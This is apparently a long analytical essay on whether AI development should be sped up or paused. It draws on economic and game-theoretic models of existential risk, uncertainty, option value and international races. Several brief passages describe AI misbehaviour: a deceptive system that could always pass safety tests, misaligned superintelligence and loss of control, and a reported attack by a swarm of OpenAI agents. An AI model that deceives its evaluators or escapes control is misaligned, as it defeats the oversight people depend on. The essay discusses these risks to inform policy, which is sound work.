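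According to the *Summary* of his *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objected to the original 2020 model because it treated consumption as the source of the risk, while the worst dangers plausibly come from technology itself. This objection largely doesn't apply to the later model, in which risk rises directly with technology.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes a single planner, while the world has about two hundred governments. Each country bears the full cost of its own safety spending but shares the benefit with all the others, so it has a reason to spend too little. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who find that governments should spend far more than they do on preventing such catastrophes, even if they care little about the distant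 future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their own result.

With AI, timing is also a problem. In the illustration, the yearly risk keeps rising until about 2050, when people start paying to reduce it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI could go from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks in 18 months. Wealth makes people safer through budgets, laws and inspectors, and few governments could put those in place that quickly.

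### Which kind of risk does AI pose?

AI poses state risk and transition risk. A powerful model that anyone can use creates state risk, because somebody may misuse it in any month. Building a much stronger model creates transition risk, because nobody knows yet what its goals will be. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves list "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk.

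For this kind of risk, they model the yearly danger as proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger but halves the number of years, so the total transition risk stays the same. Going faster lowers the total if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1, because the yearly danger then grows more than proportionally with speed.

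The table shows an invented case in which ζ is 2. Society has to take ten steps to reach safety, and taking a step twice as fast makes it twice as risky. The two right-hand columns add a state risk of 1% or 0.1% a year.

| Time for ten steps | Risk of each step | Total risk with 1% state risk a year | Total risk with 0.1% state risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 22.3% | 18.7% |
| 10 years | 1% | 18.2% | 10.5% |
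| 20 years | 0.5% | 22.2% | 6.8% |
| 40 years | 0.25% | 34.8% | 6.3% |

If the state risk is 1% a year, people should take about ten years. If it is 0.1%, the figure in the 2024 illustration, they should take more than thirty.

The December 2025 version of the paper covers this case in a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary by the business newsletter 2PM. According to the passage, the safest speed is then limited, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". 2PM concludes that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". This doesn't follow, because the safest speed can be above zero and still be much lower than the present one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do say that the safest rate "may easily be high", but they mean the growth of technology in general.

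With good policy, faster development can lower transition risk even when ζ is above 1. It prompts people to spend more on safety, and one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as when a city tests its wastewater for new diseases. Under the best policy, faster development lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the illustration. But this limit applies only once people are giving up consumption for safety. If the illustration is a guide, they won't do so until about 2050, and until then the limit is 1.

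ζ is probably above 1 for AI if safety research takes time that developers can't compress. A company that releases models twice as often has half as long to study each one before building the next, so it knows less at each step. But researchers may learn little about dangerous systems from harmless ones, in which case extra years spent studying weak models would be largely wasted.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies this disagreement using a scenario from the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Half of the danger is state risk and half is transition risk. Pausing for 12 months at the start and moving the computing power for building stronger models to safety research cuts the chance to 15%. Waiting at that stage adds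 less than two percentage points of risk, because the first model is still fairly weak.

A late pause does less good. After about month 16, even an extra month of ordinary safety research does more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause starts in the tenth month instead of the first. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points.

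These figures are only as reliable as the scenario's assumptions. The scenario's 75% is far above the medians of 5% and 10% in the survey of AI researchers, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. But the pattern makes sense for any risk that builds up over time, because waiting adds the least risk while the systems in use are still weak.

It also limits the case for hurrying towards powerful AI. A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, suggests that risk may be low now and near its peak when human-level AI arrives. Suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year for twenty years and then 5% a year for five years, after which the world is safe. Halving the length of the first period lowers the total risk by about one percentage point. Cutting the annual risk in the last five years by a tenth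 lowers it by about two points. Halving the length of that second period would lower it by about ten points, but only if the haste didn't make those years more dangerous.

### Protection from other dangers

Asteroids provide almost no reason to hurry. By Ord's estimate of natural risk, a ten-year delay in building superintelligence would add about a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. Engineers can also work on asteroid defence without advanced AI. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit.

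The case is better for pandemics, which are far more common. AI could spot an unfamiliar disease in hospital records, design a vaccine against it and predict how the virus will mutate. But vaccine design is already quick. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Most of the eleven months went on trials and manufacturing. Someone who releases a virus doesn't need to run trials or supply billions of people, so AI that speeds up biology could help attackers before it helps everyone else. Air filters, stockpiles of protective equipment and routine testing of wastewater would reduce the attackers' advantage, and people could introduce all of these now, without superintelligence.

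AI might also prevent a nuclear war by helping inspectors check that countries are obeying a treaty. If it ended the danger entirely, each year of delay would be another year at risk of nuclear war. But a country that expected its rival to gain superintelligence first might attack while it still could, and faster development would leave less time for the two to reach an understanding. Faster development reduces the risk of war only if the period before superintelligence isn't much more dangerous than the years it replaces.

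Bostrom gives a more general reason for doubt in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that devastates civilisation by default, and it could not be un-invented. In his best-known example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. This happens to be physically impossible, but in the 1930s nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make.

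The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of inventions will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and at least a few people would want to cause destruction. *Civilizational Vulnerabilities*, a summary of Bostrom's article, gives his threshold for devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. That would be mass harm, but not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that inventions this dangerous are possible.

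Suppose one ball in a thousand is black, people draw five balls a year, and the world needs thirty years to build institutions that could cope with a black one. People then draw 150 balls before the institutions are ready, and the chance that at least one is black is about 14%. If AI doubles the rate of invention, they draw 300 balls in those thirty years, and the chance rises to about 26%. If AI also halves the time needed to build the institutions, they draw 150 balls again, and the chance returns to 14%. In this example, AI leaves the risk unchanged if it speeds up invention and institution-building equally, and raises the risk if it speeds up invention more.

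The comparison with an urn leaves out how inventions affect one another. A vaccine can make a dangerous virus harmless, so an early protective invention may make a later, otherwise catastrophic one less harmful. That favours developing protective inventions first, which people can do to some extent by choosing what to fund. Bostrom thinks that making a vulnerable world safe would require much more effective policing to prevent attacks and much stronger global government. AI might help supply these institutions, since it could watch billions of people far more cheaply than human officers can. But the same system would be an ideal tool for a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, and a government that built it in a hurry, under threat, would have little time to design limits on its own power.

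### A second home

If AI could help to settle Mars sooner, Musk's idea of the planet as a backup for humanity would be a safety argument for faster development. Suppose, for example, that two self-sufficient worlds each have a 10% chance of perishing in some period. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, compared with 10% for humanity on a single planet.

But some disasters could destroy both worlds. Suppose each world faces a 10% risk of destruction, and half of that risk comes from such shared disasters. The chance of losing both worlds is then about 5.3%, which includes a small chance that separate disasters destroy each one. If nine tenths of the risk is shared, the chance rises to about 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of having a single world.

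In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that the main limit on the protection settlement offers is that some risks are shared between planets. He accepts that spreading out protects humanity against independent risks, but considers war, disease and tyranny partly shared, and misaligned AI almost entirely shared. Mars would have some protection from an accidental pandemic, because most infections would become apparent during the six-month journey.

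Distance offers much less protection against AI. Software can reach Mars by radio within minutes, and a city that needs computers to keep its air breathable would be easier to destroy than Earth. The settlers could refuse all software from Earth, but a superintelligence in control of Earth's factories could send ships. Rapid AI development might also make the city a worse backup, because a city built by robots would probably run on the same AI models as Earth, and one hidden fault could disable both.

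A Mars settlement that still depends on shipments from Earth is not a backup, because it would die soon after they stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faster AI development makes the settlement self-sufficient in 2080 instead of 2100, and that disasters which would spare Mars have a 0.02% chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. Having a backup for those twenty extra years would reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. But misaligned AI would probably kill the people on Mars too, so if faster development raised the risk from misaligned AI by more than that, humanity would be less safe overall.

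People don't have to choose between rushing AI and staying on Earth for ever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people can reach an equally bright future by safer routes. This is plausible for Mars, since overcoming most of the remaining obstacles requires long physical trials that could go ahead during a pause on superintelligence.

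Settlement may also create dangers. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space has already made humanity less safe, because nuclear missiles travel through space to reach their targets. He expects large settlements to increase the danger. The ability to push asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to push them towards it. Colonies would want independence, their people would grow apart from those on Earth, and the two could become enemies with enormous weapons. He favours giving up plans for colonisation and using space mainly to help the Earth.

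A supporter of settlement can reply that steering a large asteroid into the Earth would take years and be visible to telescopes, while a nuclear missile arrives in about half an hour. A hostile state would have little use for such a slow weapon. This argument is less reassuring if the attacker is a small group that wants to kill everyone, or if so many companies are moving asteroids for mining that nobody notices one on the wrong path. An agreement on who may move asteroids, and who must watch them, would reduce that danger without ending settlement.

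The philosopher Émile Torres is more worried about settling other stars. In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), Torres argues that settlers spread across the galaxy would develop into different species with different values. Messages would take years or centuries to arrive, so no common government could keep the peace. Each civilisation would fear an attack from the others and might strike first, so Torres concludes that people should delay settling space or avoid it altogether. One objection is that distance also makes conquest slow and expensive, and that civilisations light years apart would have little to fight over. But a civilisation that wanted only to destroy another wouldn't need to conquer it, and no one knows whether anyone could defend against a weapon that arrives at close to the speed of light.

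Torres's argument hardly applies to Mars, because governments there and on Earth could exchange messages within the hour. European empires often waited months for a reply from their colonies. They still made treaties and traded, but they also fought colonial wars, and many of their colonies rebelled.

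## How should one choose when nobody knows the probabilities?

Whether Jones's and Bostrom's calculations favour haste or delay depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and informed people's estimates differ enough to support either answer. Suppose an AI system would be worth 100 if it proved safe, −300 if it caused a catastrophe, and 0 if it were never launched. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, launching has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20. The expected value falls to zero at a 25% chance and to −60 at 40%.

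The Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. In his example, launching the AI would be the better choice at 10% or 20% but not at 40% or 60%. He doubts that anyone has grounds for choosing among these figures. He relies on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning them probabilities.

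Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that wouldn't mean the dogs were well informed.

He admits that complete ignorance is rare. People can often agree on a range of probabilities, and sometimes that is enough to decide. If everyone accepted that the chance of catastrophe was between 1% and 5%, launching the system would be worth between 80 and 96, so nobody would need a narrower range. A range of 10% to 40% would not settle whether to launch.

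One old suggestion is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, but the result depends on how people list them. If the list is "safe" and "catastrophic", the chance of catastrophe is 50% and launching is worth −100. If somebody divides the safe outcome into three versions, each worth 100, the chance falls to 25% and launching is exactly as good as not launching.

### Judging each option by its worst outcome

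Under a rule called maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so they need no probabilities. Launching could end at −300 and refusing ends at 0, so they should refuse. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between two gambles. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, almost anyone would take the second.

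John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it was suitable only when reliable probabilities are missing, people care little about gains above what they can be sure of, and the options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which stops people from blocking a project by inventing a disaster.

For AI, it is plausible that the probabilities are unknown and that the worst outcome is unacceptable. Whether people care little about the gains depends on who they are and what AI offers them. If extra money loses its value quickly, as in Jones's more cautious cases, someone who is already comfortable has little to gain from more of it, while a patient whom a new treatment could save has a great deal to gain. Sunstein thinks eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains". He also points out that the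 rule is close to trivial if people have little to lose, since nobody needs a theory to accept a precaution that gives up almost nothing.

Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk-averse. Sunstein rejects this objection under complete uncertainty, because it assumes that people have probabilities to work with. He accepts a version of it when people know the range of probabilities. If the chance of a terrible outcome is known to be between 0.02% and 0.05%, giving up every benefit to avoid it is hard to defend.

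Maximin also ranks the two options equally if the worst outcome of both is human extinction, however much more likely extinction is under one of them. Refusing is worth 0 in the example only because the example contains no other dangers. In reality, people who refused could still die in a nuclear war, or in an engineered pandemic that AI might have prevented.

An advocate of speed can also appeal to maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best upside. Sunstein suggests following it when two options have roughly equivalent downsides and one has an immeasurably better upside. A successful launch could cure diseases that a pause would leave uncured, so if the worst cases are equally bad, maximax favours launching. But two equally bad disasters need not be equally likely, and people can often judge which is likelier without putting a number on either. Anyone who chooses on that basis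 has given up maximin, which ignores probabilities. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far more dangerous than another decade of nuclear weapons has a reason to wait, while someone who thinks the opposite has a reason to hurry.

### Does precaution forbid delay as well?

Treaties and laws more often use the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a weak version from the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro: where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under it, governments could require safety tests before anyone had proved a model dangerous. The Blaze's request for evidence before governments restrict AI is compatible with this version, unless "evidence" means proof. But the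 weak version settles little, because people still have to decide whether a pause is cost-effective.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They wrote that people should take precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and they set no condition about cost. The Statement on Superintelligence is similar in spirit, since it would ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

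The philosopher Neil Manson examined a still stronger rule, the Catastrophe Principle. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on his argument, describes it as an unconditional ban on any activity that could possibly lead to catastrophe. Manson argues that this rule defeats itself. A ban on superintelligence could conceivably lead to catastrophe too, for example if one government secretly broke it and hastily built a dangerous system, so the rule would forbid both the AI and the ban. Sunstein, in *Precautions & nature*, likewise calls the precautionary principle incoherent in its strongest forms. Every option carries some danger, so a principle that forbids dangerous options forbids all of them, including delay.

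A defender could reply that the principle covers new activities, and that declining to build something isn't an activity. But the answer then depends on what people regard as normal. Building superintelligence is new compared with today's technology, but a worldwide ban enforced by inspectors is new compared with an industry that already releases stronger models every few months.

Sunstein (2006) defends a more modest version in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, favouring precautions against worst-case scenarios whenever a catastrophe is possible. One of his reasons is the distinction between risk and uncertainty. The others are that people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters, and that politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. These last two would apply even if forecasters agreed on the odds. Pandemics and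 wars are also catastrophes, so the principle doesn't automatically favour a pause in AI development. Unlike Manson's Catastrophe Principle, it lets people compare the dangers on each side.

### Paying to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that if waiting brings information, it can be worth giving up some profit to avoid an irreversible decision, even for people who have no aversion to risk. A landowner who leaves wild land alone can still build on it next year, but one who builds now can't restore it if people later discover how much they valued it. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open option value. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, applies the idea to regulation, arguing that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option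 of preventing it later.

For the AI system worth 100 or −300, suppose waiting makes everything that follows count a tenth less, so success is worth 90 and catastrophe −270. If a test during the wait reveals whether the system is safe, people launch it only when it is. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, waiting is then worth 0.8 × 90, or 72, compared with 20 for launching now. If they learn nothing and launch anyway, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 20, or 18, so the entire benefit of waiting comes from learning. (The figure is 12 if delay reduces the value of success but makes a catastrophe no less bad.)

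The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. In the last column, people launch after the wait only if launching still has a positive expected value.

| Chance of catastrophe | Launch now | Wait, and a test reveals the truth | Wait, and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | 89 | 86 |
| 10% | 60 | 81 | 54 |
| 20% | 20 | 72 | 18 |
| 40% | −60 | 54 | 0 |
| 60% | −140 | 36 | 0 |

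With a perfect test, waiting is better than launching now if the chance of catastrophe is above about 3%. People who believe any of the four figures in Sunstein's question could therefore agree to wait, although they would disagree about whether to launch today. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' 0.38% would launch now. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the threshold would fall to about 0.3%, and that person would wait too.

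The test doesn't have to be perfect. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the test passes every safe system and catches a fraction r of the dangerous ones, waiting is worth 18 + 54r. This is more than 20 if the test catches at least 4% of dangerous systems. But a test can also do harm. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, people with no test would refuse to launch. If they trusted a test that a deceptive system could always pass, they would launch, with an expected value of −54.

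Waiting is less valuable when other dangers could strike in the meantime. Suppose launching now would also remove an unrelated threat as bad as an AI catastrophe. With a 20% chance of catastrophe from AI, even a perfect test would not justify waiting if the other threat had more than about a 14% chance of striking during the wait.

Delay can also be irreversible, because patients die and a temporary ban may become permanent. *Radical Optionality*, a paper by Winter and Bullock, warns that governments may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules if they act too early, but may have lost the chance to govern AI at all if they act too late. The paper argues for building the capacity to govern AI now, whether people are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology.

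### Faster growth, slower adoption

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology that might have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that use the technology will be unable to give it up. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss:

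αN − O > μλη · [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, gₒ and gₙ are the rates at which they improve, and ρ is the discount rate. For a given sector, α is how well the new technology suits it, and δ is the damage the technology does there after a disaster. The chance that a disaster will ever come is μ. If one is coming, it arrives at rate λ, and the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology is η.

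In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a 2022 survey of AI experts, because the example also includes lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster lower the chance to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. The economy should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

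Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because the damage grows along with the technology. At the example's discount rate of 4%, a yearly loss that grows by 2.6% a year adds up to about 71 times its initial size, and one that grows by 3.8% adds up to 500 times. A short delay also matters less, because more of the benefit lies in the distant future. The effect is especially large in this example because 3.8% is so close to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, the two multiples would be about 42 and 83.

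The result also requires the damage in a sector to be larger than what the new technology produces there. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. In the model, unregulated companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since disinformation that is disastrous for democracy can be profitable for a social media platform.

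The model works well for harms that stay in the sectors using AI, such as disinformation. It works poorly for extinction, because a misaligned superintelligence in one laboratory would also harm sectors that had not yet adopted AI. Years without a disaster are also reassuring only if one could already have happened, so twenty years without a disaster from chatbots would be weak evidence that superintelligence is safe.

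### Learning by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans examines what changes if people can discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose a year's use of an AI system is worth 100 if the system is harmless and −300 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 30%. A year's use has an expected value of −20, so people who could learn nothing from it would refuse. But if a year of full use shows whether the system is harmful, they can continue for a second year only if it is harmless. With the second year's value discounted by a tenth, that year adds 0.7 × 90, or 63, and trying the system is worth 43 overall. If they can't switch off a harmful system,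 the second year is worth −18 instead, and the total is −38.

A small trial can be worthwhile even if use is irreversible. With a 26% chance of harm, full use loses a little each year. But if people start at half scale, with a 50% chance of exposing any harm in the first year, and expand only if none appears, the plan is worth about 12 over the two years. Gans finds that the chance to learn from irreversible use makes optimists more careful but can give pessimists a reason to start. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

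He mainly has in mind the harms of misinformation, lost jobs and cybersecurity threats. His argument for learning through use doesn't extend to extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson.

### A speed limit that moves

In practice, people learn both by waiting and by using AI, and the company that builds it may know more than the government. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a policy that works whatever the company knows. They assume that nobody can scale the technology back, and that the company is more willing to take risks than society is because it gains more from success or suffers less from harm.

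The proposed answer is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up the technology by each date. The government sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and can go as slowly as it likes. If it stays below the cap, it has seen bad signs or expects to learn something worth waiting for. Society is more cautious than the company, so it benefits from the restraint too. The outcome is therefore at least as good, on average, as if the government had run the technology itself.

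A policy with this guarantee could still fail if the government later had reason to change it and the company expected this. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with the guarantee that avoids this problem. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) similarly concludes that regulators who use sandboxes, which let companies experiment within limits, should change those limits only when their own beliefs change.

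The speed limit applies maximin to what the company might know and want. To set the cap, the government still needs a probability that the technology is harmful, and starting from 10% could lead to a very different cap than starting from 60%. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level of the cap and the means of enforcing it to democratic debate. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. But they wrote in June 2026, before OpenAI's swarm of agents carried out its attack.

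### When does waiting teach anything?

Waiting helps people learn about dangers that take time to appear or that researchers can study in existing systems. Some side effects of a technology appear only after years, no matter how many people use it. Researchers can also measure how much an existing model helps biologists without releasing a stronger one. Gans calls this "lab learning" and thinks it works if laboratory conditions are close enough to those outside, as they often are for drugs and building materials.

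Laboratory tests are less useful if the harm depends on how people respond to AI. A short trial might show that students cheat more with AI but miss the new ways of learning they develop over several years. People would learn more from a gradual release than from a pause, provided that they could reverse the release. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that reversal may be impossible in schools even after it becomes clear that AI is harming students' learning.

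Building superintelligence would be the most informative experiment, but it could also be the irreversible step. Weaker systems are safer to study, but they may not behave like stronger ones. In Bostrom's testing model, waiting is useful because tests provide information about the finished system. Without such information, a pause helps only through the safety research done in the meantime. People who want a pause would therefore have a better case if they stated in advance what they hoped to learn and what result would persuade them to go ahead.

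Most of the trials needed for a city on Mars would put few people at risk, and researchers could end them if they went badly. So uncertainty about whether people could live there is a reason to start those trials early.

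## Does competition leave any choice but to race?

A developer that slows down for safety may only let a less careful rival build superintelligence first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company working at its own pace has a 20% chance of beating its rival. Its system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the rival's 20%. The total risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20%, or 17%. If the company hurries, its own risk doubles to 10%, but its chance of winning rises to 60% and the total risk falls to 14%. On this argument, a responsible developer ought to race. But if the rival hurries too, the company's chance of winning might fall back to 20% and the rival's risk might rise to 30%. The total risk would then be 26%, compared with 17% if neither had hurried.

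Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, argued in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Pethokoukis has written that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and Aschenbrenner in 2024 called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes Aschenbrenner's remark and disputes it. Among company leaders, Musk has given much the same reason for competing.

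Chinese officials talk publicly about cooperation, but Chinese organisations are competing. Eddie Wu, who runs the technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

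Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each choose whether to race or pause. In their model, a country that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, but it works more slowly and runs no risk of losing control. A country that races is faster, and if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything. A country's chance of winning is

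P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is its lead over the other country and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Racing against a country that pauses adds 0.15 to Δ. The table uses these formulas to show what a country can expect from each combination of choices when the two countries are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Harm of a catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
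|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but when both race, each gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both paused. When C is 4, each country does best by copying the other. Both would be content with a mutual pause, and either would abandon it only for fear that the other was about to. The pause therefore depends on trust, but not much, because a country should pause if it sees more than about a 31% chance that its rival will. When C is 10, pausing is better even against a rival that races, because it preserves some chance that the careful side wins.

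The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when C reaches about 1.6. At that value, a government would accept a 39% chance of catastrophe to turn a certain defeat into a certain victory. Few governments would admit to accepting that risk, so if racing carries a 15% risk, the race is more likely to be a problem of trust. Governments that race anyway probably think the risk is much lower. If the risk were 5%, and racing brought the same gain in speed, the race would remain a prisoner's dilemma until C reached about 6.8.

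The 15% figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base partly on the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Those answers are compatible with many figures besides 15%.

Two other changes would make a pause easier. If the loser received 30% of what the winner gained, or if the uncertainty about building superintelligence doubled, the prisoner's dilemma would end at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. A country has less reason to cut corners when it could bear to lose, or when cutting corners might not win the race.

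Roussel and colleagues call the outcomes in the first three rows preemption, trust and safe harmony. A fourth, subversion, can occur when one country is ahead. If its lead is 0.2 and C is 2, the leader prefers to pause even if the other country races. The other country has a 12% chance of winning if it also pauses and a 38% chance if it races, so it races. The leader's caution tempts the country behind to race, as advocates of racing fear, but the leader still does better by pausing.

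Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful, which would move the world towards a stable pause. Much of their evidence, including opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes, is from 2023 and 2024. Trump has since promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Hostility, war and extra competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known early model of the race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

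Suppose everyone can see that one team leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to s − Δ to overtake, and its expected payoff is then also s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader therefore stays in front as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, at which losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 40%. If it is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

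Extra teams can increase the danger, and so can information about rivals. Teams that know exactly how close their rivals are have more reason to cut corners, which complicates the case for more openness between AI powers. Inspectors might avoid some of this problem if they confirm that nobody is training a stronger model but don't reveal how strong the existing ones are.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that if the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, as people who want to race usually believe, then a country that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. The paper concludes that racing raises the danger of a great-power war, a loss of control over AI, and too much power in too few hands at home, so rational governments would hold back if they could trust their rivals to do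 the same. Even a fairly small risk of war can make racing worse than a mutual pause. In the first row of the table, racing against a country that pauses is worth 0.57. A 13% chance of a war that left both sides with nothing would reduce that to slightly less than the 0.50 from a mutual pause.

That argument depends on the rival noticing in time and daring to attack a nuclear-armed country. A government might prefer to gamble on catching up.

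Companies have a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

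A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a company would gain 10 from building AGI and lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, so the company would rather nobody built AGI. But if somebody else wins, it gets −15. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris public policy school (2026), Dziuda explains that such companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could be why some executives both warn about AI and spend billions on it. But the excuse that the race would happen anyway is only partly true, because in the model every new entrant makes the race more dangerous.

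In the model, a company also has some reason to slow down first, because if it can convincingly commit to more safety work, its competitors should respond by slowing down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could help in the same way. Extra resources reduce the risk when there are few firms and increase it when there are many, so a blanket limit on computing power could backfire in a small industry.

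### What does a lead allow?

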